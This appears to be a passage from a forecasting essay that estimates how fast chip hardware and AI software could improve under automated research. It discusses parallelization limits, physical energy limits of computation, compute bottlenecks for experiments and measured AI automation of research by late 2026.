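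Progress can be very fast without a singularity. For the hardware loop, a thousandfold gain matters more than whether growth ever becomes infinite, and its timing depends on the minimum delay between one chip and the next.

### A thousandfold gain with a minimum delay

Suppose the first doubling takes eighteen months and AI labour grows in proportion to chip performance. One year is a reasonable guess for the minimum length of a round in a highly automated industry, since it allows six months for manufacture and installation and six for everything else.

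| Assumption | Time to grow 1,000× |
| --- | --- |
| No minimum delay | about 3.5 years |
| At least one year per round, one doubling per round | about 10.5 years |
| One year per round, tenfold gain per round | about 3 years |

In the second row, the first doubling takes a year and a half. The second would take about ten months, but the minimum raises it to a year, and the next eight also take a year each. In the third row, three one-year rounds are enough.

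The third row beats the first despite its delay because it assumes much more research effort at the start. With the original amount of AI labour, the first tenfold gain would take 5.9 years, so finishing in one year requires about six times as much effort. Without it, the three rounds would take about eight years in total because the first is so slow.

Instead of stopping at a doubling or a tenfold gain, researchers could keep improving the next design for the full year. With the same returns to research (r = 5) and no extra labour at the start, successive yearly generations would multiply performance by about 1.6, 2, 3, 11 and 3,000. Performance would pass a thousandfold in five years, so the delay would add only about a year and a half. The doubling time would shrink from about eighteen months to about a month, even though each generation still took a year.

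A delay between rounds therefore limits the pace of improvement only if the gain per round is also limited. The five-week doubling time calculated earlier amounts to a thousandfold gain in a year, so if each round took a year, it would have to improve chips a thousandfold.

Nothing in the historical record comes close to that. At 16 bits, a Rubin chip has 1.8 times the peak performance of its predecessor, with almost the same performance per watt. A 1.8-fold gain every year would double performance every fourteen months. AI researchers might combine many improvements in one design, but they would have to get all of them right without learning from the chips in between. I would therefore trust the 10.5-year figure more than the five-year one, unless AI can simulate new chips and processes very accurately.

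### How much research can happen at once

How much AI could get done in one round depends on how well research divides into parallel tasks. In most growth models, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit, even if they duplicate some of each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

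Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of a production line and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb.

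He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

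Each doubling of chip performance takes 15% more research than the last, so progress can keep accelerating only if the amount of research that can usefully run in parallel grows by more than 15% per doubling. Suppose the industry could never absorb more than ten times its present research effort. If AI supplied that much at once, the first thousandfold gain in performance would take about three years and the next about twelve. A fixed limit therefore allows one large jump in the rate of progress, followed by a slowdown.

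Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. Some computations have to wait for the results of others, and large numbers of researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work. The first reason should matter even more for chips, where an experiment may require a wafer. If an idea needs ten test wafers in sequence and each takes three months, the tests take two and a half years, whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Simulation and tests of only a few manufacturing steps can shorten the sequence, so they could matter more than additional researchers.

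AI may also raise the ceiling. Copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects a one-time gain, possibly a large one, when machines replace human researchers. Smarter models could also speed up research without adding researchers, and he expects developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied, so that they share fewer blind spots. He thinks the number of researchers has usually limited progress more than the ability to divide the work. Historical estimates of r therefore can't show where the ceiling is.

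Hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training NanoGPT (a small language model) more efficiently, and the same amount of time to do it. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time separates the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A similar experiment in chip manufacturing would need real wafers, so even a short series of trials would take years.

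## Counting the doublings left before physical limits

However good AI gets at designing chips, physics limits how much calculation a chip can do with a joule of energy. To turn such a limit into a number of doublings, divide it by the efficiency of the best current chip and take the base-2 logarithm:

remaining doublings = log₂(limit / best current chip)

NVIDIA's B300 does about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. If the limit were 2,000 trillion, efficiency could still improve a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. But estimates of the limit differ by a factor of about 10,000, mostly because they allow for different kinds of hardware.

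### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, it comes to about 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, a value also given in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10^20 bits.

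Dividing this number by the B300's 2 trillion operations gives 27 doublings, which overestimates how many are left. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one arithmetic operation involves many operations on single bits. When a chip adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it takes in 16 bits and loses 8 of them. Real circuits also produce and overwrite many intermediate results.

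Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's minimum for each bit either, because heat would often flip a transistor that held a bit with so little energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10^−18 joules). The best current transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules, roughly a hundred times as much, which leaves only six or seven doublings in the energy efficiency of the switch itself.

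A digital multiplication and addition takes thousands of switches, and moving the data can use far more energy than the arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energies of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from main memory (a picojoule is a million attojoules). So fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Designers can save a lot of energy by using simpler circuits and moving less data, even if transistors stop improving.

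### Feynman's factor of 100 billion

In 1985 Richard Feynman estimated that computers that switch with electrons could in theory become 10^11 times as efficient as the computers of the time. Koomey and colleagues compared this with their trend line, which had risen by a factor of 40,000 by 2009. A factor of 10^11 is 36.5 doublings and a factor of 40,000 is 15.3, so about 21 doublings were left in 2009.

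If efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the 100-billion-fold improvement available in 1985 will run out in about 2042. If it has instead doubled every 2.6 years since 2009, the rate for ordinary processors after 2000, the date moves to about 2064.

Improvement had already begun to slow, with some twenty doublings left before the physical limit, when Koomey and colleagues thought the large remaining potential put even faster improvement within reach. Distance from a physical limit shows how far progress could continue but is a poor guide to its speed.

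### How far today's transistors can go

Almost all current processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. To estimate its limit, Ho and colleagues add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. Leakage was small enough to ignore.

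| Quantity | Range in the model | Midpoint on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 0.03–1 attojoule | 0.17 attojoules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (C) | 20–200 picofarads | 63 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5–190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

The lowest estimate of the number of switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest allows for ten times as many transistors, because some are needed to control the calculation, and assumes that most of them switch.

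At the midpoints of the ranges, switching takes 52 attojoules per operation and charging the wires takes 55, so a joule is enough for about 9 × 10^15 operations. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is lower because switching and wiring rarely both use little energy in the same draw, and whichever uses more dominates the total.

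Comparing this estimate with NVIDIA's H100 requires converting it from 4 bits to 16. Multiplication circuits grow with the square of the number of bits, so the estimate falls by a factor of 16, to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation in the model is a factor of five in either direction, giving a range of 5.4 to 10 doublings.

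The paper gives Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is kT rather than the correct kT ln 2. This error hardly matters, because the paper's range for the energy per switch covers a factor of 33. Voltage matters much more, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy of the wires 36-fold, or more than five doublings. But voltage has been very hard to lower since Dennard scaling ended. The shortest wires in the model would also require transistors about 2.5 nanometres apart, compared with 48 today.

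Newer chips are only slightly closer to the limit. The B300 is about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, which leaves about seven doublings. Measuring the B300 directly at 4 bits leaves 8.5, because its 4-bit arithmetic is only about six times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, while the conversion behind the first estimate assumes 16 times.

In June 2026 IBM presented a technology that stacks transistors vertically. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 technology and could reach the market within about five years. If 70% more efficient means 1.7 times as many operations per joule, the gain is up to about 0.8 doublings from five years of research. CMOS can still improve, but better transistors alone are improving it slowly.

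Mamaluy and colleagues are more pessimistic about transistors and more optimistic about other designs. Their target is 1,000 to 100,000 attojoules (0.001 to 0.1 picojoules) per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems use, or 7 to 13 doublings. But they put today's systems at 10 to 100 picojoules, while the B300's specifications imply about 0.5 picojoules for a 16-bit operation at peak performance. Starting from the B300, the target is only 2 to 9 doublings away. Much of the gap between the two starting figures probably arises because theirs covers whole systems in real use, so a limit for whole systems should not be compared with a chip's peak efficiency.

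A US Department of Energy roadmap aims to improve efficiency a hundredfold within ten years and a thousandfold within twenty. The first decade would match the old pace of one doubling every eighteen months. The second would bring only another factor of ten, or one doubling about every three years, so even this ambitious plan includes a slowdown.

The limit on energy efficiency eventually limits how cheap compute can get, because even free chips would need electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If chips were free and electricity cost the same as now, compute would be 11 times cheaper. If the chips were also 207 times as efficient, compute would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings of performance per dollar. Beyond that, compute based on this technology could get cheaper only if electricity did.

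### Six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more chips

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers technologies beyond CMOS. It starts with 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule and assumes that an 8-bit operation needs about ten erasures, eight for the bits that disappear and a few for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 21.5 doublings, above today's level of about 10^13. Forethought rounds this to about six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings. Based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, CMOS could provide about two of the six, and the other four would need a different technology.

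Twenty doublings is closer to an upper bound for ordinary, irreversible computing than to a forecast, because it assumes circuits that erase each bit with nearly the minimum possible energy. If each erasure takes 100 kT for reliability, the limit falls by a factor of 144 and only about 14 doublings remain. AI might not need that much energy per erasure, since neural networks can tolerate some errors.

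Forethought estimates that more chips could increase compute by about five orders of magnitude. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, and its share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. The combined factor is 300,000, or about 18 doublings, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.

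The first part looks much more plausible than the second. If the power that AI chips use grows 1.8-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about eight years. But people use roughly 20 terawatts of energy, so a 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about a third of the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth, oceans included. Forethought adds another nine orders of magnitude for capturing all of the sun's output in space, which would be a project for a civilisation that had already been through an intelligence explosion.

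Davidson and colleagues use the same estimates, which they call very rough, and convert them into steps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If capability keeps its recent relationship to effective compute, better chips could supply about two such steps and chip production on Earth about two more.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could use less energy per operation than the bound. Frank explains in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that an ordinary logic operation wastes roughly all the energy in its signal, whereas a reversible one can reuse part of it.

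Doing this takes two changes to the chip. Its logic has to keep enough information to run each calculation backwards and recover the inputs, so it doesn't have to erase them. Its voltage has to rise and fall gradually, because sudden changes turn electrical energy into heat. The energy can then move back and forth between the circuit and its power supply.

Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Its test chip, Ice River, combined reversible logic with this kind of power supply on the same chip. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, or about half a doubling of energy efficiency, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that the company believed the technology could halve the electricity needed for many calculations, which would be one doubling.

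Vaire's chips were still a proof of concept in April 2026, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Vaire states on its website a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Outside engineers quoted by Science News found the test exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become common.

The main drawback of reversible chips is speed. Hannah Earley, one of Vaire's founders, told FirstPrinciples that running a reversible chip at half the speed reduces its energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed using half the electricity. But if this pattern continued, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would require a thousand times as many chips.

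At current prices, it isn't worth buying more chips and running them slower to save electricity. Suppose a reversible chip costs as much as an H100 and uses the same energy at full speed. Doing an H100's work at half speed then takes two chips, which cost $60,000 in total, and saves $1,500 of electricity. If chips were a hundred times cheaper, running them about 3.2 times slower would minimize the total cost, cutting it from $3,300 to about $1,900. Reversible computing could therefore help most once chips are cheap and electricity is the main expense, or where no more power is available at any price.

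### Very cold chips and analog arithmetic

Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's minimum, but the refrigerator also needs energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy at about 4 kelvins (−269°C). The minimum there is 72 times lower than at room temperature (300 kelvins). But even an ideal refrigerator needs 71 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, which brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators need more.

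The bit could still use far less energy than ordinary transistors, which use thousands of times the minimum. But it is a single memory bit, and a useful AI chip would also need superconducting logic, a lot of memory and connections to warmer equipment.

Analog circuits represent numbers as amounts of charge instead of strings of bits, so a few transfers of charge can replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication. Mamaluy and colleagues think this could reach their energy target. The circuits would need transistors designed for smooth, accurate signals rather than for being fully on or off, and engineers don't yet know the ideal properties of such transistors. Chips that imitate the brain with ordinary digital transistors still face the limits of CMOS, though they can save energy on some tasks by doing less work.

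None of these technologies is ready to replace CMOS when it stops improving. AI researchers might develop one much faster than human researchers could, but they would probably have to develop new factory processes as well as new designs.

### How long the remaining doublings would last

The table shows how long chips would take to reach three of the limits if the first doubling takes eighteen months. The last two columns use the earlier estimate for fully automated chip research, and the final one also assumes each doubling takes at least a year because of production delays.

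| Limit | Doublings left | Steady 18 months | Each 10% shorter | Each 43% shorter | Each 43% shorter, but at least a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's transistor technology (Ho and colleagues, from the B300) | 7 | 10.5 years | 8 years | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Ten erasures per operation at 100 kT each | 14 | 21 years | 12 years | 3.5 years | 14.5 years |
| Ten erasures per operation near Landauer's minimum (Forethought) | 20 | 30 years | 13 years | 3.5 years | 20.5 years |

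If the doubling time is steady, a more distant limit mainly adds years of progress. If doublings keep getting shorter, a more distant limit also raises the maximum rate of progress, because progress has more time to accelerate. In the fourth column, the seventh doubling takes almost ten months and the twentieth takes about ten weeks, so the nearer limit would end the acceleration while progress was still too slow to count as an explosion.

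In the fifth column, the seventh doubling takes 20 days, so an explosion would be well under way before chips reached the CMOS limit. Reaching the twentieth doubling takes almost the same time as reaching the seventh, because the last thirteen doublings take less than a month in total. No factory could work that fast, so the final column is a better guide.

In the earlier example where researchers keep improving each design for a full year, the first four generations make chips about 106 times as efficient. The fifth would otherwise improve efficiency by another factor of 3,000, but the CMOS limit leaves room for a factor of only 1.3.

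Progress would probably slow before reaching any limit, as the last improvements become harder to find. Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and grows as capability rises. For steady exponential growth the equation is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. If K is 141 times the current level and growth starts at close to one doubling every eighteen months, chips reach half the ceiling after 10.7 years and 90% of it after 15.5. Without the extra term they would pass the same two levels after 9.2 and 10.5 years.

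The seven doublings left in CMOS would fall short of a thousandfold gain by about a factor of seven. If AI's power use grew 1.8-fold a year, using more electricity would close that gap in a little over three years. A hardware explosion much larger than a thousandfold would need a new technology or an enormous expansion of the power supply. Physical limits therefore don't prevent an intelligence explosion, but they limit the contribution from better chips, and for today's technology that limit is fairly low.

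## Judging whether software could carry the explosion on slowly improving chips

An intelligence explosion might not need faster progress in chips. More efficient software lets developers run more AI researchers on the chips they already own, and those researchers can then look for the next improvement without waiting for new chips. Whether this loop would accelerate depends on how quickly ideas for better software get harder to find and how much compute it takes to test them.

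### The returns to software research

As with chips, the loop accelerates if r is above 1. Most people use the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It compared rates of software progress in three fields of AI with growth in the number of published papers, as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error.

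The central estimate of r for chips is about 5, so the true value could be much lower and still be above 1. The estimates for software have much less room for error, and counting papers is a crude method. Research in one field can show up as progress in another. Most language models, for example, use residual connections, which came from computer vision. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, so larger training runs may have produced some of the progress that the method credits to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

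Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The pace of progress therefore grows by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, with each doubling of software efficiency, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Software efficiency in training now doubles about every 4.5 months. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

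4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

This is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed when millions of AI researchers join. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They trust the ratio of λ to β more than either number. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, with a range from 37 months when r is 1.2 to 14 months when r is 1.9.

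The 17-month figure is also close to the 19-month point where the same series reaches infinity and the equation breaks down. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks, but training a leading model takes about three months, so most improvements would have to reach existing models in quicker ways, such as short rounds of extra training.

### When ideas need testing

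The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, and a developer with a hundred times as many researchers but the same chips can't run a hundred times as many experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this situation, with AI labour growing in proportion to the quality of software while compute for experiments stays constant.

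How much the extra labour helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, for example when researchers choose them more carefully, and effort grows without limit as labour grows, even if K never changes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Effort still has no ceiling, but labour has to grow a hundredfold to raise it tenfold. When σ is below 1, a fixed K puts a ceiling on effort, however much labour is added.

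| σ | Effort with 100× the labour | Effort with 10,000× the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× | none |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | none |
| 0.83 | 6× | 15× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Equal weights probably overstate labour's contribution. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts compute at 59% of research spending. Counting only research staff, and including pay in shares and a broader set of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%, so Ho and Whitfill use an average of about two-thirds. With that weight and σ at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort only 4.6-fold (the cube root of 100), and only a third of r counts towards the software loop. Even the estimated r of 1.9 for language models falls to 0.63, which is too low for the loop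 to accelerate.

Returns below 1 rule out lasting acceleration, but a large enough jump in labour could still bring a short burst of very fast progress. With r = 1.4, λ = 1 and a compute share of two-thirds, suppose labour jumps a hundredfold and then grows with software efficiency. A thousandfold gain in efficiency then takes about three and a half years on unchanged chips. It takes about nine months if labour instead jumps ten-thousandfold, roughly the step from 2,000 people to the 20 million researcher-equivalents estimated for OpenAI. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, but progress starts so fast that the slowdown hardly matters at first. The weakest assumption is that σ stays at 1 when labour is ten thousand times more plentiful than anyone has observed. Limits on how much research can run in parallel would also slow the burst.

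### Four laboratories, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute use. They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%.

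Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. This gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On that estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so slowly improving chips would not stop an explosion.

But the models also grew, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs:

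number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than a full training run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

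The results differ because the two versions price research compute differently. One uses the price of a single calculation, which fell, and the other uses the cost of an experiment at the scale of the largest models, which rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute in both cases. That suggests compute can replace labor if its price was falling, but that companies can't do without compute if its price was rising.

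In the second version, better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-size training runs by the same factor. The bottleneck eases only if x keeps rising, however large it already is. For the number of experiments to keep up with ten doublings of AI labour, experiments would have to become a thousand times smaller relative to the largest models while remaining as informative.

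The estimate of zero is weaker evidence than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. With that assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps to explain why it fits almost perfectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate of OpenAI's compute for 2024, which puts only 10% of research and development compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The dataset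 is most useful for showing that it matters whether small experiments can replace large ones.

### The case for a bottleneck and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI originally expected a software explosion to end before efficiency had improved tenfold, based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is about 0.7. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, with equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. He finds that implausible because such researchers could improve every part of the process, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones, whereas a washing-machine factory offers far fewer opportunities of this kind.

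He also points out that economists measured σ in data where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best in the company.

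Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. Because ideas get harder to find, a thousandfold gain in software on fixed chips would still take about two and a half years with that ceiling, assuming r is 1.4 and labour is unlimited from the start. With the ceiling of 5.7 for manufacturing, the same gain would take more than 14 years.

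Davidson's reply to the point about frontier experiments is less convincing. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. He argues that if these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, and larger training runs may have produced much of what looked like software progress.

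Anson Ho makes this newer case for a bottleneck in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute. The measured benefit of the same invention grew as developers trained larger models. If much of software progress works like this, it would slow when training compute stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers were looking for ideas.

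This evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. Ho also thinks that better training data explain a large part of software progress, and AI systems might improve data without larger training runs. He estimates that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, whereas many estimates of r assume threefold growth. That alone would roughly double r, since r is a ratio of growth rates and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. On balance, Ho still considers a software explosion less likely than he did before.

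Past discoveries can support either side. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that researchers had discovered the three largest advances in the study, including the transformer, with experiments about ten million times smaller than today's leading training runs. Both can be right, since an idea can show promise at small scale even if its full benefit appears only at large scale. But it is hard to tell such ideas from those that show promise and then fail. One of the researchers who trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

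Ho and Davidson disagree more about the arguments than about the outcome. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. A better answer would need experiments, and Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they discover with less compute.

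### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The estimates so far treat running a model on less compute and making it more capable as the same kind of progress. This would mean that enough copies of a weak model could replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two kinds of progress. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

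An intelligence explosion on fixed chips requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the pace is limited by the tasks that people still have to do, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover a growing number of tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one.

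For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research staff at leading developers:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are continuously compounded, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He combines it with the share of research time spent on tasks of each length, counts only the growth that came from software, and gets returns of 3.45.

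When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the ranges the evidence allows, the returns for capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. Chan and colleagues estimate that task length has more recently doubled about every three months. Using that figure would raise the returns for capability to around 5 but hardly change the result, because efficiency is the constraint.

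Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of a software explosion. His model does not include compute for experiments, so it leaves out the strongest objection. Counting experiments as two-thirds of research input, and including their growth, lowers the returns for efficiency to 0.8. If σ is 1, only a third of that 0.8 counts, or less than 0.3.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as efficiency. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale, which made training just 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those were the only gains available on fixed chips, the returns for efficiency would be about 0.1. Tadepalli gives this estimate a weight of one-sixth, which is defensible because it measures training, while the number of AI researchers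 depends on how much compute models need to run. A similar measurement of efficiency in running models would be more useful than another estimate of how capable the models are.

### How much of the research AI was doing by late 2026

All these calculations start from the point when AI can do most or all of AI research, and by late 2026 it was doing a growing part. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic got this figure by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI had automated it.

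Chan and colleagues quote broader descriptions from OpenAI, which says it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google, which says it does so in almost all work that involves writing code. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging tasks from real research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

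The figure for code overstates how close research is to full automation, because research involves more than writing code. Even if AI did 26% of all research work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They measured AI progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when AI brought no clear productivity gain. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, a gain of only 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as fast.

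Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high, and if it were twofold, the gain would be 4% per point. But they also assume that software efficiency grows only threefold a year. At the tenfold rate that Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% gain would already exceed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining even if it isn't yet.

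### How slowly chips could improve

Suppose AI does all the research and the compute for running and testing AI keeps doubling at a steady rate. In the long run, each doubling of compute then brings

1 + r / (1 − s × r)

doublings of effective compute. The 1 is the new hardware itself, and the fraction is the software progress that follows from it. The symbol s stands for labour's share of research effort. It is 1 if research needs no compute for experiments, one-third in the case where σ is 1, and 0 if σ is below 1, because experiments eventually set the pace. Once s × r reaches 1, software progress needs no new chips.

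The table uses r from 1.2 to 1.9 unless it gives another value. The middle column shows how much effective compute grows if only chips improve, at the recent rate of 49% a year in performance per dollar. Today, with budgets also rising, the growth is about tenfold.

| What limits software research | Yearly growth with only better chips | Doubling time of compute needed for 1,000× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
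| Labour alone, r above 1 | keeps accelerating | no growth needed |
| Labour alone, r = 0.9 | 54× | 12 months |
| Labour and experiments, σ = 1 | 3.3× to 12× | 3.6 to 7.4 months |
| Experiments of any size, σ below 1 | 2.4× to 3.2× | 2.6 to 3.5 months |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | 1.5× | 1.2 months |

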